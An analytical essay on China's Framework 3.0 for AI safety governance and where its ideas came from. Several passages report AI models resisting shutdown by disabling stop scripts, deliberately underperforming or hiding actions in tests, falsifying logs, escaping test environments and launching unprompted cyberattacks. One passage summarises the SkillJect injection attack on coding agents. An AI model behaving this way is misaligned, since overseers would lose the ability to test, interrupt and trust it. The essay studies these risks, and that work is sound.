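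Officials sounded more eager for an AI law in 2026. The State Council's plan for the year called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to the policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reports that an NDRC spokesman promised on 31 July to speed up the AI law. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, spoke of speeding up "basic and comprehensive" legislation and of safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Neither report gives a date for a draft. Two articles in state media in April openly opposed such a law, arguing that conditions were not ripe or that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

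On 6 November the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The organisation is a Chinese proposal for cooperation between states on AI development, rules and standards, so ratifying the agreement does not by itself give developers new duties.

A law would matter most for frontier capability evaluation. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, ministries cannot create new licences on their own, and the CAC's procedure for generative AI is formally only a filing. To require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model with certain dangerous abilities, the government would need a law or a State Council decision. Zhou Hui's proposal for a "safety valve" in the AI law would partly fill this gap by letting the State Council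 suspend high-risk technologies.

Not all of the other scholars' drafts go that far. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University published a 13-page draft basic law, less than half the length of the two earlier expert drafts. It would prohibit some uses of AI, including terrorism and harm to national security, and treat others as high-risk. Systems with abilities such as large-scale dissemination, automated decision-making or social mobilisation would count as high-risk if they could cause systemic harm. The listed abilities mostly concern influence over society and do not include self-replication or evading human control. A model that could help design a pathogen would probably qualify under a separate heading for activities that affect life and safety. But the scholars deliberately left the details to later regulations, so ministries would have to decide what to test for and which results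 should stop a release.

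## Framework 3.0 of September 2026: what was kept, sharpened and added

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan. This voluntary guidance went further than China's binding rules, which dealt with everyday faults. It kept the principle on preventing loss of control and added coverage of AI that deceives the people responsible for it and AI that improves itself. The IDAIS scientists had put both subjects among their red lines in March 2024, but TC260 had left them out of the first two versions.

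The CAC again guided the drafting. Its release notice, which Xinhua republished, names two of the participating organisations: the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. The notice does not mention CNCERT, which organised the drafting of Framework 2.0, but its list of participants is incomplete.

The notice again ties the series of frameworks to the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, but the text also has a newer Chinese source. In the preface, TC260 commits to "strengthening risk awareness and ensuring safety and controllability" (强化风险意识、确保安全可控). Xinhua had used exactly the same words as the title of its commentary on Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026, two months before Framework 3.0. Xi's influence on the text is therefore much easier to show than any influence from the scientists.

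### What TC260 kept

Framework 3.0 largely keeps the structure of version 2.0. TC260 still sorts risks into inherent, application and derivative ones, pairs them with countermeasures, and grades them by the same three factors. The appendix on trustworthy AI remains, as does the fifth principle, whose Chinese heading (可信应用、防范失控) is unchanged.

Under that heading, TC260 wanted strict precautions in 2025 against any loss of control that threatened human survival and development. In 2026 it wants stronger prevention of "prominent risks" such as loss of control over the behaviour of agents (智能体行为失控), which it says requires laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 kept the requirement that AI always remain under human control but removed value alignment from this principle. Threats to human survival now come under the first principle, together with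 threats to national security, the public interest and people's rights.

The new version is less dramatic and more practical. An agent that deletes the wrong files can count as a loss of control over behaviour, which gives companies a problem they can work on now. But TC260 still uses *shikong* loosely. In a passage on groups of robots, the word describes a single malfunctioning machine (单体失控) that could disrupt a whole warehouse or production line.

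Framework 3.0 also keeps the risk of AI escaping human control altogether. TC260 mentions it in the introduction to the risk classes, as a derivative risk that could "even" arise alongside AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics.

### Models that deceive their evaluators

The most important addition is "behaviour deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期), listed among the inherent risks of models alongside made-up answers and malicious prompts. TC260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. It may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or get around safety protections. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

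In Framework 1.0, TC260 placed AI's acquisition of outside resources in a distant future, together with AI becoming self-aware and seizing power. The new entry treats acquiring such resources as a defect that a model can have today, and does not tie it to self-awareness.

TC260 also explains that the model misbehaves because doing so helps it finish its job. This explanation was missing from its 2025 account of loss of control, and it is close to the scientists' argument about why a system with a goal might resist being switched off. A neighbouring entry gives a cause in training, which is that the model does not properly absorb the safety rules if developers do too little safety alignment.

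A box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" describes models that kept working after users told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the script that would have stopped them. Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Still others tried to raise their test scores by exploiting flaws in the test environment, and ended up breaking into real systems outside it. The last example fits the events of July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face.

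TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control and interrupt models and to trust safety tests. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report contains a similar warning about tests, but it also defines loss of control and discusses how likely it is. TC260 does neither in the new entry or the box.

The Singapore Consensus of July 2026 (Bengio et al.) overlaps with Framework 3.0. It has separate sections on assessing the risk of loss of control and on secure infrastructure for evaluations, which matters more once models start breaking out of tests. TC260's new entry covers only AI that undermines control, while the Consensus also discusses passive loss of control. A shared interest in secure testing is too general to show that TC260's drafters borrowed from a document only two months old.

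The red line on deception, which concerns AI that misleads its creators about its own dangers, predates all three versions of the framework, so it allows a closer comparison. TC260 itself warned in February 2024 of AI that might "deceive humans", but left the subject out of Framework 1.0 and the passages on control in Framework 2.0. The table tracks this idea and three related ones through the framework's descriptions of how AI might behave.

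| Idea | IDAIS red lines, March 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI deceiving its makers or testers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI improving itself | Yes | No | No | Yes, in the preface |
| AI seeking power or outside resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI refusing instructions or shutdown | No | No | No | Yes |

The wording of Framework 3.0 is closer to the scientists' red line on deception than TC260's clause of February 2024 was, because it now describes models hiding their abilities from evaluators. But the scientists wanted to rule such systems out, while TC260 lists deception as a fault that models may have.

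The delay also suggests that the red line was not the main source. The scientists' statement was the same in 2024 as in 2026, and TC260 left deception out twice. The evidence changed in the meantime, and some of the new evidence was Chinese. In a paper summarised by Concordia AI, researchers from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some agents falsified logs and hid errors to keep running when shutdown seemed possible. Others bent the rules to help the party they were working for. Models with stronger reasoning did not behave better, but they tended to break rules openly and justify it instead of using deception.

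The paper's main finding, that agents put finishing the task ahead of the rules, is almost identical to TC260's explanation of the new risk. That explanation also fits tests by a Fudan University team, in which weaker agents did harm through incompetence while stronger ones disguised their misconduct as legitimate work. A drafter who followed Chinese research would already have known most of what the new entry contains.

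### Whose evidence TC260 credits

TC260 is vague about where its examples come from. The first box begins "according to relevant industry reports" (根据业界相关报道). The word translated as "reports", *baodao* (报道), normally means news coverage, whereas a formal report, such as the International AI Safety Report, is a *baogao* (报告). The phrase therefore suggests news stories about the industry more than a scientific assessment. A second box, on cyberattacks, cites "related research and tests" without naming any.

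The preface, the principles and these two acknowledgements do not name any scientific assessment. The preface names only the two earlier frameworks as the basis of the new one, and the contents page lists acknowledgements but no bibliography.

Other people writing about Chinese policy did cite the scientists, four months before Framework 3.0. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) describes analysts who cited the International AI Safety Report to argue that general-purpose AI was advancing rapidly and that its risks had become a global issue. They also warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other security problems. The report was therefore known in this debate, and TC260 may have left it out simply because the committee rarely names its sources.

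The vocabulary is better evidence, and at least some of the drafters had probably read AI safety research or Chinese accounts of it. TC260 lists "interruptibility" (可中断性) among the qualities it considers at risk, and AI safety researchers have used that term for about a decade to discuss agents that do not resist being stopped. "Recursive self-improvement" is an older term. But both were in wide use, so they don't show that the drafters drew on the joint statements in particular.

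### Cyberattacks that nobody ordered

In Framework 1.0, TC260 was mostly concerned with people who use AI for cyberattacks. It keeps that concern in Framework 3.0 and notes that an attacker can now direct a complex operation in ordinary language. It also fears that defences with fixed rules will fail against attacks that adapt, and that uneven progress in AI will upset the balance of cyber power.

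A separate entry covers attacks that no person intends, in which an agent working on a legitimate task oversteps the rules, forms its own intention to attack and carries out the attack. TC260 thinks serious cases could cause large cybersecurity incidents without warning.

The second box explains how this could happen. Agents may have permission to use networks, run programs and change files. If the limits on a model's behaviour are weak and nobody is monitoring it in real time, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real actions. TC260 adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks.

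TC260's new entry on agents that launch cyberattacks without being told to is the closest it has come to the fourth red line, on autonomous cyberattacks. The scientists, however, objected to the ability itself, even if a person had ordered the attack. After the summer of 2026, a cybersecurity committee would have had good reason to write about unprompted attacks even without the red line, so the entry is only weak evidence of the scientists' influence.

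### Self-improvement and catastrophic risk

TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. Recursive self-improvement means AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next system. Progress could speed up while people contribute less to it. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control, and calls for attention and vigilance.

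The passage makes the unexplained "leap" in Framework 2.0 easier to understand. Self-improvement is a possible cause, and TC260 describes it as a trend that has already begun. The first red line requires human approval for self-improvement, but TC260 sets no such condition in the preface.

AI Safety in China lists recursive self-improvement among the topics of a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, shortly before Framework 3.0 was released. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan, who were among the scientists behind the international documents. A drafter who heard them could have added the passage in time, since a preface is easy to revise late. But Zheng Nanning had raised the same danger at the 2025 conference, seven weeks before Framework 2.0, and TC260 did not include it then. By 2026 AI companies were also discussing it openly. The forum makes this one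 of the more plausible traces in Framework 3.0, though there is no evidence that anyone brought the idea from the forum to the committee.

TC260 also calls for active study of "consensus norms" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则). It does so in the introduction to the principles, without explaining there which risks are catastrophic or who has to agree. TC260 seems to mean governments, because the fourth principle names the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, as a platform for reaching a global framework.

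The IDAIS scientists had already listed such norms, which a committee wanting to adopt the red lines could have used as a starting point. TC260 instead left the content open for later negotiation. Its call also resembles the World Internet Conference's November 2025 proposal, whose wording was close to that of Framework 2.0.

### From the agent report to the appendix

Agents get more space in the new framework than deception or self-improvement do. The appendix on agents, "Agentic AI risk management framework", is the longest of the three and takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. TC260 had been working on the subject for most of the year.

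Agent safety was one of six priorities for AI safety standards in the committee's 2026 work plan, according to Concordia AI. Early in the year, the agent OpenClaw attracted so much interest that Chinese cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings about such systems. TC260's research report on agents followed in the spring. Concordia AI took the report as a sign that the authorities were moving from one-off warnings to a more systematic approach.

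TC260 prepares standards partly through research reports. In the preface to its March 2026 report on industrial embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines), the committee describes its research reports as technical reference and support for decisions on national cybersecurity standards. Six months later, Framework 3.0 had separate headings for embodied AI and agents.

The agent report's division of risks by function also largely carries over. Framework 3.0 sorts the risks of agents into four groups:

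- Identity and permissions: someone steals an agent's credentials, or the agent has more access than it needs.
- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands its instructions, or an attacker substitutes a different goal.
- Use of tools: an attacker tampers with a tool or plug-in that the agent relies on.
- Memory: the agent stores false information, or someone steals what it has stored.

Perception, one of the functions in the report, is missing from this list but appears under embodied AI, where a robot may misread its surroundings because of a blocked camera or a false signal.

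Concordia AI describes an attack called SkillJect that illustrates the risk from tools. Researchers tested it on AI agents that write software. The attack hides malicious code in an add-on package and puts innocent-looking instructions in the package's documentation that lead the agent to run the code. It worked 95 percent of the time across four models, compared with 11 percent for a simpler method.

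On 1 July 2026 TC260 followed the report with a practice guideline. According to *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* by USITO, a trade association for American technology companies in China, the guideline should help people and organisations assess, deploy, operate and retire agents safely. Stronger rules may come later, since the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) includes a plan for a mandatory national standard on agent security.

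The appendix therefore has its own Chinese history, which began with security problems in products already in use. That history is enough to explain why TC260 wrote the appendix, without the scientific documents. The scientific documents may help more to explain the deception entry, which concerns the model underlying an agent and goes beyond the operational threats that dominate the agent report.

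### How officials and analysts read the new version

Agents were also the main theme of the official publicity. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng calls the separate treatment of agents and embodied AI a structural shift. Wen explains that people used to move real-world activities into cyberspace, whereas agents now act in cyberspace and affect the real world. Wen sees no fixed balance between safety and innovation, and wants safety measures tightened or relaxed according to the risks that appear as the technology develops. The interview excerpts do not mention deception or self-improvement.

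Foreign coverage paid more attention to human control and to relations with the United States. On the day of the release, China's foreign ministry sharply criticised an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic. Lim (2026) explains in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Amodei wrote about the grave risks of AI but also described its development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Lim concludes that Beijing wants an equal part in setting AI standards. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, Chinese policymakers largely consider AI powerful but governable.

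These readings fit the text of Framework 3.0, in which TC260 lists severe dangers and treats them as problems that officials and companies can manage. Two days before Xi and Trump appeared together in Washington on 25 September, AI Safety in China examined what the framework "tells us before Xi meets Trump". The drafters may well have had American readers in mind, but the timing is weak evidence for this because TC260 has released every version in September.

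Officials in China said more about how to test AI systems. CNR quotes people from both drafting organisations named in the release notice. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an evaluation system with three layers: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Li also wanted evaluators to keep changing the content and settings of their tests as the technology developed.

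Li spoke as if this system already existed. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre was more cautious, saying that compliance testing was incomplete. Wang said China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. The framework is guidance, so neither official could point to a duty in it to take part, although regulators can use it to judge companies.

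The three layers would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result. They would help much less against a model that hides its own abilities, because the company, the third party and the regulator could all run the same test and get the same false result. The grading scheme counts a system's level of intelligence as one factor, so a model that deliberately does badly in tests could also receive too low a grade. Changing the tests, as Li suggested, would help if models could no longer recognise them. Evaluators could also examine a model's internal workings, or compare its test results with its behaviour in ordinary use. Wang's list of urgent gaps did not include tests for deception.

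## Rival explanations of the overlap

The dates of TC260's warnings follow the scientists' statements only loosely. The committee wrote about self-copying AI and biological weapons shortly before the IDAIS scientists agreed on their red lines. It wrote about self-improvement, models that deceive their testers and the impossibility of recalling published weights long after scientists had raised these concerns. The main exception is power seeking, which TC260 added six months after the red lines.

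In the table, a trace is "modest" if the international documents explain it somewhat better than other sources do, and "weak" if a drafter could easily have written it without the international documents.

| Concept | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 | Framework 3.0 | Binding duty on companies | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | One sentence | Principle, appendix and countermeasures | Principle kept, with agents as the main example | No | Weak |
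| AI seeking power or outside resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Modest |
| AI deceiving its testers | No | No | Yes | No | Weak |
| AI improving itself | No | No | In the preface | No | Weak to modest |
| Weapons knowledge | Yes | Yes, in more detail | Unconfirmed | No required test | Weak |
| Open-weight models | Inherited flaws, not tied to open weights | Inherited flaws and criminal misuse | Adds that developers cannot repair every copy | No required test for dangerous abilities | Weak |
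| Frontier capability evaluation | General safety tests | Regular tests for loss-of-control risk | Warning that models may cheat in tests | No, only content tests | Weak |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for ordinary faults | None |

The clearest traces of the scientists' ideas are outside the framework, in two voluntary texts: the red and yellow lines of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights. At least four explanations could account for why these ideas are easiest to find where legal force is weakest.

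### Influence through scientists

If scientists brought these ideas to the drafters, the framework should contain some distinctive parts of their documents, such as a definition or a threshold. New ideas should also appear fairly soon after the scientists published them or met officials. They would probably appear in guidance before rules, since scientists sit on expert committees more often than they write regulations.

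The group behind Framework 2.0 was broad enough for this to happen. The acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, whose staff later contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, along with leading research laboratories and universities, and the country's most influential technical organisations close to the government, according to Sheehan and Singer.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained Framework 2.0 on the CAC's website, and some of his colleagues at the laboratory had contributed to the first Singapore Consensus five months earlier. The CAC evidently trusted the laboratory to interpret the text, but Wang may not have helped draft it.

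The World Internet Conference report of November 2025, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), brought scientists and the regulator closer together. The CAC organises the conference, and Zeng Yi, who led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had sat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. The conference report lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua, Peking University and the think tank CAICT. Foreign experts such as Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton also took part, but the writing group consisted of researchers at Chinese institutions and conference staff.

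Zeng and colleagues cite the IDAIS meetings as an example of how academics build agreement on extreme risks. They also look for lessons for AI in the international bodies that deal with nuclear safety, climate change, trade and public health. AI Safety in China summarises their proposals, which include shared testing platforms, cross-border early warning, and emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments or halting a model's deployment.

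The conference report came out two months after Framework 2.0 and cites it, so it could have influenced only Framework 3.0, most plausibly its call for "consensus norms" on catastrophic risks. AI Safety in China said the report could shape the CAC's views because the conference is close to the CAC. However, the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety, which suggests that experts were raising AI safety without much interest from political leaders.

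The IDAIS meeting of July 2025 is a test of how quickly ideas moved. In their Shanghai statement, the scientists wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The signatories included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to AI Safety in China. Seven weeks later, in Framework 2.0, TC260 still described AI escaping human control as a future possibility. It first treated such behaviour as a present fault in Framework 3.0, fourteen months after the Shanghai meeting.

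The drafters may have finished most of Framework 2.0 by July, which would explain the first of those gaps. Contacts with officials that month were also mainly outside the CAC. Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. The official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed with Hinton.

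The timing of the fifth IDAIS meeting, held in London in April 2026, fits better. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from a university institute, reports that the participants warned of cyberattacks by non-state groups with limited technical skill. They wrote that, on current trends, such groups could acquire some of the attack methods of states within a year. Five months later, TC260 included an entry in Framework 3.0 on how AI lowers the skill needed for complex attacks. But TC260 gave no time estimate and did not compare attackers with states, and that summer's break-ins could explain the entry equally well.

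Influence through scientists therefore explains the Shanghai laboratory's framework well and is a plausible explanation for the inclusion of power seeking in Framework 1.0. It explains Framework 2.0 much less well, since the drafters used neither the scientists' definition of loss of control nor their idea of marginal risk.

### Common exposure to the same research

A drafter could have learned about nearly all these dangers without meeting any of the scientists, because Chinese institutions follow foreign work on AI safety closely and summarise it for others. A team at Tsinghua CISS regularly tracked policy news, think tank reports and academic papers on AI and international security. Its eleventh digest, in November 2024, previewed the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) summarised the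 second edition of the Safety Report for Fudan University the same month it came out.

In the preface to its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risks, the think tank CAICT acknowledged that it had drawn widely on international initiatives, the efforts of various economies and the experience of industry. It also saw understanding of AI risk converging around the world.

If the overlap came from shared reading, the framework would use the field's general vocabulary without the peculiarities of any one joint statement. Its text would change when new evidence appeared, whether or not the scientists had issued anything. Shared reading would also give no particular reason to expect binding rules, because learning about a danger does not give a regulator new powers or a workable way to inspect for it.

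TC260's treatment of deception fits this explanation well, because TC260 added the subject only after evidence of deception had accumulated, and it credited industry reports. The preface to Framework 2.0 also fits, because the drafters wrote there that they revised the text in response to new kinds of models.

Self-copying is harder to explain this way, because TC260 still treated it as a future possibility after the Fudan experiment. A committee following the research would probably have known of the result. TC260 may have found the experiment unconvincing, or may not have wanted to rewrite a sentence it had already settled on.

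Common exposure also overlaps with influence through scientists, because the Safety Report is among the sources everyone reads. Someone who learned about deceptive models from Liu and Yuan's summary would have got the idea partly from the scientists, without speaking to any of them. The explanations differ on whether the drafters would have written the same text if the joint documents had never existed. For most entries in Framework 3.0 they probably would have, since companies and Chinese laboratories had published similar findings of their own.

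### The Party's demand for controllable technology

By far the closest match in wording is a speech Xi Jinping gave in July 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American AI safety institute MIRI, quotes the speech in English. Xi called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to strengthen security and prevent abuse and malicious use. Two months later, TC260 listed the same items in the same order in the fifth principle of Framework 3.0.

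TC260 also writes in the preface that it seeks the correct answers to four "questions of the times" (时代之问) about AI. It does not list them, presumably because Chinese readers would recognise them. They are probably the four at the start of Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), an article about the same speech: how humans should coexist with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep pace when technology challenges ethics, and how to achieve inclusiveness as the divide widens.

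No known passage in any version of the framework follows an international scientific document closely enough, and for long enough, to make the source clear, as six consecutive items copied from the Singapore Consensus would.

If doctrine explains the overlap, official formulas should enter the text soon after leaders use them, as they did here. Doctrine should also produce the most legal force, because ministries are expected to act on the leadership's priorities. That fits the binding rules on content, labelling and the protection of minors, where the Party's aims coincided with powers that regulators already had. It fits loss of control less well, since no binding rule covers it yet, although regulators have had only a few months since Xi's speech to write one.

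Doctrine is also a weaker explanation of Framework 2.0 than of Framework 3.0. TC260 used "preventing loss of control" in the heading of a principle ten months before Xi's speech, and Xi's speechwriters may have taken the phrase from the framework. Leaders had asked for human control of AI before the framework came out, and Premier Li Qiang did so again in Shanghai in July 2025. But their general demand for control does not explain why the drafters mentioned self-copying or the pursuit of power.

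The official phrase "safe and controllable" (安全可控) is not specific to AI either. China's National Security Law of 2015 applies it to core information technology, critical infrastructure and data, where the worry was mainly that someone else might control them. An official could support controllable AI for years while thinking only of foreign suppliers and leaked data, and not of a model that resists its operators. Reusing the phrase for a new danger makes that danger easier to discuss inside the government, but outsiders then have more trouble telling when the meaning has changed.

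Scientists may also have influenced the doctrine. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo, said in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 asks in much the same words whether AI will go beyond what humans can foresee and control (超出人类的预判和掌控). The preface resembles Zheng's remark more closely than it resembles anything in the red lines, though the English version quoted here, from AI Safety in China, may not reflect his exact words. The resemblance suggests that a Chinese scientist's ideas could have reached Chinese policy without passing through any international statement.

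### Diplomacy and the foreign reader

China also has reasons to write about severe risks for readers abroad. A government that wants a larger part in setting global rules needs to show that it takes the dangers seriously, and a voluntary framework is an easy way to do so. Passages written for this purpose would likely use terms that foreigners recognise, especially in English, and appear around the time of international meetings, but they would not need legal force in China.

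TC260 has published every version of the framework in both Chinese and English, and the English text of Framework 2.0 is firmer than the Chinese in places, including on regular testing for loss-of-control risk. The CAC's release notice, translated by Geopolitechs, quotes a CNCERT official saying that the framework would help advance cooperation on AI safety under multilateral mechanisms. Lin (2025) presented the framework to English readers in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily under the headline *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, which puts collaboration first.

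Hong Yanqing's comments in China Daily are the most direct statement of an international motive. Jiang reports Hong as saying that by moving closer to international norms, China was responding to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good" and offering a "China solution" to global governance. The remark carries some weight because Hong's explanation of the framework had official backing. But China Daily is an English-language paper with many foreign readers, so an expert speaking to it has reason to stress cooperation.

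Some passages may draw on China's own diplomatic texts. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference released in July 2025, proposed safety guidelines for open-source communities, emergency response and a global framework for sharing information on threats. Seven weeks later, in Framework 2.0, TC260 discussed the risks of open-source models at greater length and called on countries to share information about AI threats. The drafters could have known from the Action Plan, without the Safety Report, that these subjects mattered to the government.

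Diplomacy explains the passages on cooperation and perhaps the call for consensus norms in Framework 3.0, but very little of the rest. Nine pages on the permissions, memory and tools of AI agents would serve no diplomatic purpose, nor would advice to keep an old copy of a model in case the new one fails.

### Who the framework is for

For Sheehan and Singer, one of the main questions about Framework 2.0 is who it was written for. If TC260 wrote it mostly for foreigners, it is part of China's AI diplomacy. If the main readers are Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, it is more likely to reflect what Chinese experts believe and to preview future rules.

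They acknowledge the evidence for an international audience, including the English translation and the link to the Global AI Governance Initiative, but conclude that the framework is primarily domestic. Their main reason is that the first version led to work on Chinese standards. They also note that TC260 released the text at China's cybersecurity week, a thoroughly domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later. At the UN, China presented a different and vaguer initiative on spreading AI through the economy. They think China hopes to lead by example and is not working toward a particular agreement.

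The argument from venue is persuasive, because China had already used events abroad to address AI earlier that year. One of the country's seven most senior officials warned of unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January, and Chinese institutions launched the CnAISDA network at the Paris summit in February, according to Concordia AI. The English of Framework 3.0 also shows signs of haste. Its contents page misspells "management" and translates the same Chinese term as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. A government writing mainly for foreign readers would probably have checked the text more carefully.

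The best reply is that only some parts of the framework led to standards. Finished standards cover labelling, training data and content security, which Chinese regulators cared about anyway, but none deals with AI that escapes human control. The standards therefore show that most of the framework has a domestic purpose, but the passages on severe risks could still be meant for foreign readers.

Sheehan and Singer's reading is still more likely for those passages, though that reply has some force. TC260 had planned a standard on loss of control in January 2025, in a document for Chinese standards writers. It then kept the subject in the framework's third version and connected it to faults in agents that Chinese companies were already selling. On 10 September 2026, four days before that version appeared, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of loss of control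 and of AI in biology. A text can also be meant for both Chinese and foreign readers, since officials who are worried about a danger may be glad to tell foreigners so.

### Whether academic debate matters

Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that many discussions of AI governance among scholars and well-known commentators seemed to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". The debate was still intense, it said, but Chinese AI policy had entered a calmer phase after several years of enthusiasm, and the government had become more cautious.

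If that is right, influence through scientists is a less likely explanation of the overlap. The legislature has not adopted any of the scholars' drafts of an AI law, which supports this doubt. Geopolitechs also expected the government to replace CnAISDA with a new intergovernmental organisation as its main vehicle for AI safety abroad. In Framework 3.0, TC260 names the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in its principle on international cooperation, which partly supports that expectation.

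But academics can also affect policy outside public debate, perhaps more effectively. Geopolitechs itself describes how TC260 sought consensus on Framework 1.0 by gathering input from across the AI community. An expert whose essays officials ignore may still change a sentence as a member of a drafting group, particularly in a technical document that creates no duties and threatens no ministry's powers. Geopolitechs was writing mostly about the CAC's reluctance to issue more binding law, and its judgement on that has held up well. For guidance, however, the pattern in the table is what one would expect if experts could add warnings but could not turn them into obligations.

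Xi's speech, which came ten months after Geopolitechs made this assessment, showed that at least one idea from the debate on AI safety had reached the top leadership. It is unknown whether the idea came from academics or from officials who had seen the same failures of AI agents as everyone else.

### What is missing from the drafting record

A list of the people who wrote Framework 2.0 would be the most useful missing evidence. The organisations named in the acknowledgements show who might have met whom, but not who wrote the principle on loss of control. A list like the one in TC260's February 2024 requirements for generative AI services would let researchers compare the drafters with the signatories of the IDAIS statements and the contributors to the Singapore Consensus.

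Dated drafts would help almost as much. TC260 publishes drafts of its standards for comment, but no early drafts of the framework appear to be public. If the principle on loss of control was already in a draft from December 2024, neither the first full Safety Report nor the Singapore Consensus could have prompted it. If it first appeared in August 2025, the Shanghai meetings of July would become a much more likely source. A draft that included deception, with a note explaining its removal, would show that the drafters had considered one of the scientists' main concerns and chosen to leave it out.

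Nobody has published the comments that companies and ministries made on those drafts either. Alibaba might have softened the passages on open models, or it might have asked for them to avoid stricter rules. The diplomatic explanation is also hard to test without the comments. If the foreign ministry asked for "consensus norms" in one of them, that would settle where the phrase came from.

Interviews with drafters could fill some of these gaps, but a scientist may overestimate the effect of a meeting with officials, and an official may prefer to credit Xi's speeches over a foreign report. Working documents from before September 2025, such as a reading list, meeting minutes or an email with the Safety Report attached, would be better evidence.
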